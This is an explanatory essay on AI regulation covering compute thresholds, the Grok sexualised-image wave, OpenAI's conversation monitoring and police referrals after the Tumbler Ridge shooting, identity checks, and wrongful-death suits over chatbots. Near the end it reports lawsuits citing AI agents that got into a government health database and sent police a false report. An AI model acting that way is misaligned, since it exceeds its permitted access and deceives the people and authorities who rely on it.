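Legislators have to define in general terms which models their rules cover, because most of the models do not exist yet. Many apply their rules to models whose training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations, called a *compute threshold*. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations and California's is 10^26.

### Counting the operations

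Two numbers give a good estimate of training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B, therefore needs:

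6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

That is 63% of the EU's threshold and about 6% of California's. The same model would cross the EU's threshold after training on about 24 trillion tokens and California's after about 240 trillion.

One can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe both methods. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip does 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, about 5,300 of these chips would reach 10^25 operations in ten weeks. In practice it would take longer, because chips rarely run at full speed.

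Besides reporting serious incidents, the provider of a model above the EU's compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks and keep it secure. The provider can still try to show that its model poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate models as posing systemic risk on grounds other than compute. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict access to them since August 2026.

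In California, crossing the line triggers SB 53's duties to report incidents and publish information, the heaviest of which also depend on revenue.

### The 2024 argument over thresholds

Heim and Koessler made the main case for thresholds when hardly any model had crossed one. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. Compute is also hard to game, because a developer that cuts it to stay under the threshold will normally get a weaker model. Cloud companies can check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets, and could also be required to check who is buying the computing. A threshold also spares small firms, since Heim and Koessler put the computing for a 10^25 FLOP training run at about $7 million in 2024 prices, and for a 10^26 FLOP run at about $70 million.

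They accepted that compute is a crude measure of risk. More compute usually makes a model better at predicting text, which usually gives it more abilities, which usually make it more dangerous, but each link is imperfect. They therefore wanted to use thresholds only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer testing.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, thought even this too optimistic. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she pointed out that small models were overtaking much larger ones. Cohere's Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, which had 176 billion. Better data and training methods explained much of this progress, so a fixed number of operations would soon correspond to a different level of capability. No government had justified its choice of threshold either.

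Hooker points out that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more personal data, but that both problems appear far below 10^25 operations. A rule that starts at that level therefore does not cover many models that already have these problems.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged the purpose of thresholds, but the two sides held similar views on present harms. Heim and Koessler wrote that rules against bias in hiring, education and public services should depend on how people use a system, and that privacy and copyright rules should cover general-purpose models of every size. They thought most AI rules should not depend on compute.

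### What has changed since

Developers can now achieve the same capability with less training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the most widely discussed threat to compute-based regulation, because increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold.

Users can also make a model more capable after training by letting it do more computing on each answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below the threshold could match one above it this way. The gains are limited, since a model as old as GPT-4 might waste most of the extra computing if it got 100,000 times as much. A rule that counted this computing would have to depend on how each customer uses the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found that none imposes a duty based on computing at the time of use.

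Developers can also stay under the threshold through distillation, because a smaller model that learns from a larger one can be nearly as capable but take fewer than 10^25 operations to train. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that this may not work in the EU, where officials can also classify a model by its test results. The AI Act's recitals also count the computing used to generate synthetic training data.

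Budgets have also grown, so more models exceed the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10^26. A threshold meant for a handful of models could cover many ordinary ones and still miss a few dangerous small ones.

Officials have changed compute thresholds less than changes in the technology would suggest. The Commission has the power to amend the EU's threshold, but its July 2025 guidelines kept it at 10^25. The guidelines also set out when a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, this usually happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning typically uses under 1%, so a company could remove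 a model's safeguards and stay far below that threshold.

In January 2025, President Trump revoked the federal reporting rule for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California adopted the same threshold that autumn in SB 53, which requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions by January 2027 and every year after.

### The images made with Grok

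The largest known wave of AI-generated sexual images shows that a size rule may have little effect on a present harm, even when the company is large. According to a lawsuit Virginia later filed, xAI opened Grok's image generation and editing to all users in December 2025. People on X, the social network Elon Musk also controls, could post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress that person.

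The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million for the whole period. The New York Times (2026) estimated more conservatively that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

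The nonprofit's estimate for children was about 23,000 images. That is half a percent of the total, so it must be based on only about 100 images in the sample, which an AI-assisted analysis had classified. The true figure could be several thousand higher or lower. Both studies also counted sexualised images, a wider category than illegal ones. Errors of this size would not change the conclusion that abuse occurred on a huge scale.

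xAI first limited the feature to paying users, which Virginia says "simply made that generation profitable". X restricted it further on 14 January, but the separate Grok app reportedly went on undressing people (Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

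Governments responded with laws that have nothing to do with training compute:

- Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok.
- Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation in January. In July the MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards, as Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, reported.
- The EU opened a case against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks of their services. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) asks, among other things, whether X should have sent in a risk report before adding Grok.
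- Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under consumer-protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies misrepresented their safeguards, and wants $2,500 for each wilful violation (Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

If the model behind Grok was above the EU's compute threshold, xAI also had to assess and reduce systemic risks at the time, but the Commission could not fine model providers until August. SB 53 took effect in the middle of the wave of images but does not cover them. None of the actions listed here relies on either law.

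Enforcement of the law that fitted best, the EU's Digital Services Act, has been slow. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that X had filed three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them. In one report, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The Commission had not reached a decision more than ten months after opening its case.

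### A harmful system far below any threshold

Grok at least belongs to a company that trains very large models, but many harmful systems are tiny. A developer might train a hiring tool that scores applicants with 100 weights by running through a million old applications 100 times. By the same rule of thumb, this takes 6 × 100 × 1,000,000 × 100, or 6 × 10^10 operations. The EU's threshold is more than 150 trillion times higher. If the decisions on those old applications were biased, the tool can still learn that bias and apply it to every applicant.

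Simple scoring models have done serious damage in public benefits. The Dutch tax authority used a risk model that treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign that a claim for childcare benefit might be wrong. The model was part of a wider scandal in which officials falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and which brought down the government in 2021. No plausible compute threshold would have covered that model, because a threshold low enough to do so would also cover ordinary spreadsheets.

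### Does a size rule displace other rules?

Leaving out the hiring tool creates a scope gap. This gap alone makes no applicant worse off, because the tool would be just as unregulated without the threshold. A conflict arises only if legislators pass a size rule instead of a rule on hiring, or if enforcing the size rule uses up staff and money that other rules need.

Cohere Labs' *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) warns that thresholds could divert people and resources from near-term risks. It explains how this might happen but does not measure it.

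The order of recent events in the EU does not by itself show that the rules for general-purpose models pushed back those for high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, which the European Parliament approved by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions (*AI Act*, 2026), postponed the high-risk rules, including those for systems used in employment, according to the European Outdoor Group's *Council final green light on AI Omnibus*. Enforcement of the general-purpose rules began on schedule, according to ComplexDiscovery. But the official reason for the delay was to prevent legal uncertainty, and the same law added the ban on nudification systems.

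Enforcement staff are scarce. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before its new powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). National authorities will enforce most of the hiring rules, so it is not obvious that the unit takes staff away from that work. Competition for staff could grow because the Omnibus also expands the enforcement role of the EU's AI Office (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The delay in the Grok case may have another cause, as Vergnolle describes intense pressure from the US government to scale back enforcement of the Digital Services Act.

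American attempts to override state laws have so far come mostly from opponents of regulation. The proposal the Senate rejected in July 2025 targeted state rules on AI of any size. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in the order he criticised Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination by name. California's SB 53 overrides only local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so it does not stop a Californian city from regulating hiring software.

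Measures against catastrophe would clearly conflict with measures against present harms if Congress regulated only the largest models and, in the same law, barred states and cities from regulating any AI. New York's hiring audits would then end, with nothing to replace them. The ban on state and local regulation would cause this damage, and Congress could adopt a compute threshold without including it.

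### Triggers by use, reach and capability

Legislators can make a rule depend on how people use a system, how many people it affects or what it can do. The table compares these triggers with compute in three cases.

| Trigger | Existing example | Grok's images | Small biased hiring tool | Small model that can help make weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU line at 10^25 | Perhaps, through systemic-risk duties | No | No |
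| Use | EU bans and high-risk list | Yes, since 2 December 2026 | Yes, from December 2027 | Only if the law lists that use |
| Reach | Digital Services Act, 45 million monthly EU users | Yes, through X | No | No |
| Capability | EU's power to classify models by tests | Not directly | No | Yes, if somebody tests it |

Rules triggered by how a system is used fit present harms best. The EU's new ban applies to any system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, whether it runs in a data centre or on a laptop. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). That is more than twice the maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. The weakness is that legislators have to identify a harmful use before they can ban it, and the EU's ban took effect eleven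 months after the wave of such images made with Grok.

Reach is easy to measure once a product is popular, but by then the product may have hurt many people. The case of X also shows that a company can leave a new feature out of its risk assessment, so a regulator has to decide which connected services count. For hiring software, the number of users is the wrong measure, because a tool that screens 100,000 applicants may have only one user, a recruiter. European privacy law offers a better model. It requires an impact assessment when an organisation processes personal data "on a large scale", and most member states have based that scale on the number of people whose data is involved. A similar rule for hiring tools could count the people they have screened.

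Capability is the measure closest to what safety researchers fear, and a capability threshold would catch a distilled model that a compute threshold misses. But capability tests are expensive and come late, and a developer's tests might not reveal everything its model can do. Heim and Koessler therefore wanted to use compute to select models for testing, and the test results to determine which safeguards those models need. Hooker preferred an index of several measures, with a threshold that moves each year so that it always covers the same top percentage of new models. That would stop the number of regulated models from growing as fast as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* predicts, although a dangerous model could escape regulation because many others had become more dangerous.

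## Monitoring conversations and checking identities at a cost to privacy

Rules about models do not cover what individual users do with them. AI companies look for dangerous users themselves, mainly by scanning conversations, and a mass shooting in Canada made their methods a political issue. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Two were relatives at her home, and six were at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account more than seven months earlier but had not told the police.

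### What OpenAI knew and why it stayed silent

In June 2025 Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days and set off automated alerts, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Israel National News relayed. OpenAI's abuse-detection staff classed the account as "furtherance of violent activities" (Associated Press, *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago*, 2026). Some employees wanted to alert the Canadian authorities, but the company's leaders decided against it because its rule at the time required an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (quoted in Geist, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, 2026).

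The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, admitted in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company had found a second account only after the killer's name became public. OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return had missed it.

Nobody can know whether a police visit in June 2025 would have prevented a shooting the following February. The detector worked, and any failure came when people decided what to do about the flag.

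### What changed afterwards

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for referrals more flexible. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before the company considers the danger imminent. Specialists in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account. It also promised to give Canadian police a direct contact and to improve its detection of returning users.

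The letter dates the new criteria only to "several months ago", and Global News could not get OpenAI to say exactly when they took effect. If OpenAI loosened its criteria before February, it could have gone back through old cases and found Van Rootselaar's in time. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon asked the company in March to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. Solomon said OpenAI had agreed, but the company did not confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

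OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, so outsiders cannot tell how much difference the new criteria made. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in 2027.

Officials in British Columbia want to know what ChatGPT told the Tumbler Ridge shooter. In September, the province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and the company has asked a court to overturn the order (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*). The province has also sued OpenAI, and its attorney general says the company refused to hand over the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

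The federal government's online harms bill, House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), was already before Parliament by June. It covers large social media platforms and chatbots that can simulate a relationship with the user. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to end the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. This could help with both self-harm and violence without requiring a report to anyone. No study has yet tested whether users would call the service or open another chatbot.

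The bill would not require operators to tell the police. They would have to disclose to a new Digital Safety Commission their criteria for police referrals, "if any", and how many referrals they make. The government could add measures for emergencies by regulation. The bill was still in committee in early December, and MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) predicts amendments in the new year.

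### From automated flag to police referral

Monitoring begins with software similar to the filters that block dangerous requests, but it alerts the company instead of, or as well as, refusing to answer. Employees or contractors then read some of the flagged conversations. They can dismiss the alert, warn the user, ban the account or pass the case to colleagues who decide on referrals. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI in 2025 had human reviewers read threats against other people, while ChatGPT steered users who wrote about hurting themselves towards help. OpenAI said then that it did not report self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

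A company can review past conversations only for as long as it keeps them. The retention periods in this table come from policies the two companies published in 2025.

| | OpenAI, ChatGPT | Anthropic, Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them; up to five years if the user allows training on them |
| Deleted chats | Normally up to 30 days | Normally up to 30 days |
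| Conversations that break the rules | Longer, for security or legal reasons | Up to two years, and the classifier's scores up to seven |
| Voluntary disclosure to police | Imminent and credible risk to others, judged more flexibly since the change of criteria | When Anthropic judges it necessary to protect anyone's health or safety |

Anthropic's wording gives the company more discretion because it does not require the danger to be imminent. Neither policy gives a user the right to be told about a referral or to contest it.

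### Why most alarms are false

As with filters, most alarms are false when the danger is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has a billion users and 1,000 of them are planning serious violence. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other users would flag 900 dangerous users and about a million others.

- True alarms: 0.9 × 1,000 = 900
- False alarms: 0.001 × 999,999,000 = 999,999

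Only about one flagged user in 1,100 is dangerous. Reviewing each flagged user for five minutes would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for about 40 people. A large company could afford this, but strangers would read the private conversations of a million innocent people.

Suppose the reviewers recognise 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly pass on 1% of the others. The police receive 810 real cases and about 10,000 false ones, so roughly 12 innocent people get a visit for each dangerous one. If the reviewers wrongly pass on only 0.1%, the police receive about 1,000 false cases, and nearly half of the referrals are justified. Either way, 190 dangerous users are not referred.

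The harm from a false alarm grows at each stage. Few people would mind much if software scored their message and nobody saw it. Having a reviewer read someone's confession is intrusive, and sending armed police to the home of someone in a mental health crisis can be fatal.

Real detectors also wrongly flag some people more often than others. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists ordinary reasons for discussing violence with ChatGPT, such as fiction, history and fear after an attack in the news. A crime novelist or a survivor of abuse is therefore much more likely to trigger an alert than someone who asks for recipes.

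### Gains for both kinds of harm

Monitoring is meant to reduce catastrophic risk by catching users who spread a dangerous project over many harmless-looking questions. A filter that judges one exchange at a time may let them all through, but a person who reviews the account can see what the user is working toward. In 2025 OpenAI said it might notify the police about egregious attempts to misuse its models for biology. No company has shown that monitoring stopped a mass-casualty attack, so that benefit is inferred.

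The same systems also catch people who do smaller harms. In February 2026 OpenAI banned romance scammers, fake law firms and an operation that smeared Japan's prime minister, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). A reviewer could also notice a man who keeps asking where his former partner spends her evenings, although no public figures show how often that happens. The bans' effect on the number of victims is unknown, because a banned scammer can open another account, as Van Rootselaar did.

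Child abuse material accounts for by far the most reports. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. OpenAI explains that several reports can concern one user or one image, so the figure is not a count of offenders. The center passes reports to the police.

These reports outnumber the referrals for violence by several hundred to one, partly because US law requires companies to report such material once they know of it. The material is also easier to detect, because software can compare uploaded pictures with digital fingerprints of known abuse images and almost never flags an innocent picture by mistake, while there is no comparable list of sentences that people write before a shooting.

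New images have no stored fingerprint to match, so software has to estimate whether they show child abuse, and its mistakes can seriously harm innocent people. In 2021 Google's system flagged photographs that a father in San Francisco had taken of his young son's infection for a doctor. Google closed his accounts and reported him. The police found no crime, but Google refused to restore the accounts, and he lost years of email and family pictures.

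### Chilled speech, leaks and lawsuits

People can become more careful about what they ask when they know that someone may be reading. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell abruptly after Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 how much internet traffic the US government was watching. Reading about terrorism is legal, so most of the lost readers had probably done nothing wrong. Penney measured a before-and-after change on an encyclopedia, so a similar effect on chatbots is likely but inferred. It could deter some people from asking for help with violent thoughts.

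Stored conversations can also leak. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The database held more than a million log entries, which included users' chats. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch.

Courts can force a company to keep what it promised to delete. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including conversations that users had deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted to search them for copies of their articles. The order suspended the usual 30-day deletion for most users until late September, but did not cover business customers with special contracts. The court later made OpenAI give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. This loss of privacy came from a dispute over copyright,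 another present harm, rather than from a measure against catastrophe.

Police and other agencies ask for the logs too. OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of conversations in the second half of 2025, and disclosed data in 62 cases, covering 84 accounts. It received 146 in the next six months. Those numbers are very small compared with the number of people who use ChatGPT, but agencies can obtain a log kept for safety for any purpose a court approves, which in some countries includes pursuing dissidents.

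### Checking who the customer is

A *know-your-customer rule* requires a provider to verify who its customers are before serving them. Banks have been subject to such rules for decades. AI policy has three versions of the rule.

| Check | What the provider collects | Who may be shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Verified access to sensitive abilities | Identity documents, or details of an employer and its work | Students, amateurs and people from unsupported countries |
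| Customer checks by computing providers | Name, address, payment details, contact details and internet addresses | Customers from sanctioned countries, and anyone who needs anonymity |
| Age checks | Account history, a photo ID or a face scan | Children, and adults who look young or have no ID |

Verified access intrudes least on the public's privacy, because only people who want a risky ability have to identify themselves. Since April 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to provide a representative's government-issued ID before they can use some models through its programming interface. Anthropic has programmes through which security teams and life scientists can apply to use abilities that its filters block. An ID check reveals little about what a customer intends, but it makes a ban harder to evade. Van Rootselaar would have struggled to open a second account under a verified name,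 but OpenAI would have had to check the identity of every ChatGPT user.

Checks by computing providers are meant to reveal who is training a dangerous model on rented chips. A rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report those training very large models. To find out which customers are foreign, a provider would have to ask all of them, including someone who rents a single server for a website. Egan and Heim had suggested a narrower scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), with checks only on buyers of enough computing to train a frontier model. There are few such buyers and nearly all are companies, so hardly anyone would lose privacy. The narrower scheme would also miss a small specialised model, because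 training one takes too little computing to trigger the checks.

Knowing customers' nationality also makes it easier to exclude people from particular countries. If Anthropic had held full identity records, it could have obeyed the June 2026 export controls by cutting off only foreigners, and Americans would have kept their access.

Of the measures against present harms, age checks affect the most people. Bill C-34 would ban children under 16 from having accounts on large social media platforms until the Digital Safety Commission approves a platform's safety plan. MediaPolicy.ca expects platforms to approve most adults based on their search and posting history, and to require a photo ID or face scan from anyone who seems close to 16. The ban would not apply to chatbots, though they would have to keep children away from pornography.

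Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, reports that some MPs who support the bill have admitted to worries about compulsory age verification. LeBrun (2026), in *Mark Carney’s Plan to Check Ages of Social Media Users*, reports that advocacy groups warn of "significant harms" to vulnerable communities. Teenagers who cannot talk about their sexuality at home, for example, might lose the only place where they can. These harms are predictions, but stored identity documents have already been exposed. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had gained access to about 70,000 users' ID photographs through a contractor. Many of those users had sent them in to prove their age.

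Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told MPs to delay the ban until the commission can examine platforms' safety plans. Platforms with good plans would then never have to check ages to enforce the ban, so the delay would protect a great deal of privacy and might leave children only slightly less safe.

ChatGPT estimates users' ages from signals such as when they are active, and an adult whom it mistakes for a minor can send a selfie to a verification company. In October 2026 OpenAI decided to withhold practical details about weapons from users it takes to be under 18, even when they show no sign of violent intent, while some other new limits apply at any age (Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*). So an age check adopted to protect children may also make a school shooting slightly harder to plan. However, Van Rootselaar was 18 by the time of the attack, and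 the information is easy to find elsewhere.

### What each remedy would miss

*Clio* (Tamkin et al., 2024) presents Anthropic's system of the same name, which lets a company study how people use a chatbot without anyone reading their conversations. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. The system then discards groups with too few users and checks the descriptions for private information. An analyst might see that several thousand people asked for help with essays, but not who they were.

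Clio can find things that a search of individual conversations misses. It found a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked like a violation. Aggregate analysis can also estimate how common a problem is, such as how many ChatGPT users discuss suicide. But a tool that hides small groups will also hide a lone attacker. Such a tool might have shown OpenAI that some users were describing shootings, but somebody would have had to trace the group back to individual accounts to find Van Rootselaar. Aggregate analysis can therefore replace a lot of research on users, but it can't replace the search for a particular dangerous person.

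Short retention loses much less. A detector that reads messages as they arrive does not need old ones, so a company could delete unflagged chats after a few days and still catch most open threats, though it would miss a plan that builds up over months. Solomon asked OpenAI to reopen old cases when its criteria changed, which a company could not do if it deleted flagged chats quickly as well. Bereaved families and the privacy commissioner would also lose the record they are trying to obtain. As a compromise, Bill C-34 would require social media operators to keep removed violent content for one year and then normally destroy it. The bill has no matching rule for chatbots.

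Narrow triggers reduce false alarms but miss more attackers. In the example of a billion users, a stricter detector might flag only those who name a target, a weapon and a date. If it wrongly flags 0.001% of harmless users instead of 0.1%, false alarms fall from a million to 10,000. But if it catches only 30% of the 1,000 dangerous users, it misses 700 instead of 100. OpenAI's old standard for referrals was similarly narrow, and the Tumbler Ridge case did not meet it.

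A legal duty to report would take the decision from executives who may fear bad publicity, but a company that can be fined only for failing to report will report almost everything. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy objects that such a duty would make companies surveil and disclose private conversations on a scale that is hard to reconcile with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. It also regards police reports as a last resort that does nothing to make the chatbot safer. Geist would rather make companies publish their standards and how many referrals they make. That seems the better first step while nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its referrals are right, though publication alone would not have sent anyone to check on Van Rootselaar.

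Independent review need not reduce detection. Outside experts could read a random sample of flagged cases, with names removed, and judge both the referrals and the decisions not to refer. A few more people would see private conversations, but the company would learn about cases it had wrongly referred or wrongly held back, and urgent cases could still go straight to the police. Bill C-34 does not provide the access these reviewers would need. Researchers accredited under the bill could request some of an operator's data, but only from an inventory that leaves out what users and chatbots write to each other.

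The commission would learn how many referrals each company made, to which police forces and in what circumstances. It would not learn the most useful figure, which is how many referrals led the police to a real threat. The commission could use that figure to work out how many innocent people OpenAI's looser criteria expose for each dangerous person they catch. The government could still pass a regulation requiring companies to report it.

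## Liability for chatbot deaths and for catastrophic risk

Companies monitor conversations to stop users before anyone gets hurt. When that fails, or when the chatbot itself causes the harm, the victims or their families can sue under *tort law*, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls tort law America's default way of governing frontier AI. Tort law can deal with a single death, but it has trouble with a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or closes the courts.

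A company is liable for *negligence* if its failure to take reasonable care caused the injury. A seller is liable under *product liability* for injuries that a defective product causes. For some defects this is *strict liability*, meaning the injured person need not prove carelessness. Ordinary damages compensate the victim for the loss. Courts can add *punitive damages* to punish and deter, but US courts normally do so only for malice or recklessness.

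### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the maker of the app Character.AI in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after becoming attached to its chatbots. The company argued, among other things, that product liability covers tangible goods, not software, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

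In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead, including the wrongful death claim (Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025)). The key ruling was that the app counts as a product so long as the defect lies in its design, not in the ideas or expressions within it (Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*). Under that test, a missing age check could be a defect, but a character's opinions about death would be harder to sue over.

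The company had also argued that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. The judge was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. The free-speech group FIRE complains in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that she gave the question only a cursory look.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed either ruling and no jury decided whether the app had caused the death. The deal covered Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The filings did not disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI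 agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

Other courts can disagree about what counts as a product. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* calls the question unsettled. A Missouri appeals court has treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product. In 2023, a California judge ruled that social media platforms are not products but let negligence claims against them proceed.

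### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

The California ruling may matter more, because most of the suits over ChatGPT are in that state's courts. Matthew and Maria Raine filed the best-known suit in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They say ChatGPT encouraged him. Their lawyers prepared for either answer on the product question by alleging both defective design and failure to warn under strict product liability, and again under negligence (*Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*). The design claim rests partly on the allegation that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026)).

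The Raines also allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o to one week so that it could launch the model a day before a Google product. If a jury believed this, the finding could support punitive damages. OpenAI answers that the model passed thorough tests, including on users' mental health. It says ChatGPT told Adam more than 100 times to seek help, that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that it did not cause his death (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)).

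In February 2026 a California court ordered twelve cases against OpenAI to be handled together (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). Raine is one of them, and lawyers expected four more suits filed in October to join. The outcome of the argument there over whether a chatbot is a product will shape the rest of the litigation.

Some of the newer cases involve violence against others. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). OpenAI would find that defence harder to make about Tumbler Ridge,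 where its staff had read the conversations and discussed calling the police.

### The states sue over both kinds of harm

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, but each state filed in its own courts. The main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company called its products safe, especially to parents, when they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide and delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and collecting children's data. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

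In the same complaints, the states also object to "rogue" agents and cite the attack on Hugging Face. Iowa's complaint has a separate count on how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The suits therefore apply one legal theory, that OpenAI misled the public about safety, to both a present harm and an early loss of control. A state that proves deception normally does not have to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the Raines' case.

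In November four nonprofits sued five AI companies over loss of control. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents such as an agent getting into an Australian government health database and another sending Philadelphia police a false report. One plaintiff, Heat Initiative, campaigns for children's safety online. The suit asks for court orders, not damages, so the nonprofits need not price a catastrophe that has not happened.

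The suits may already have led companies to change their products. OpenAI introduced parental controls about five weeks after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped allowing under-18s to have open-ended chats in November 2025, while Garcia's case was pending. Regulators and journalists were also pressing both companies at the time, so the lawsuits may not be the only cause. Nobody has measured whether fewer teenagers were harmed as a result.

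### Weil's proposal

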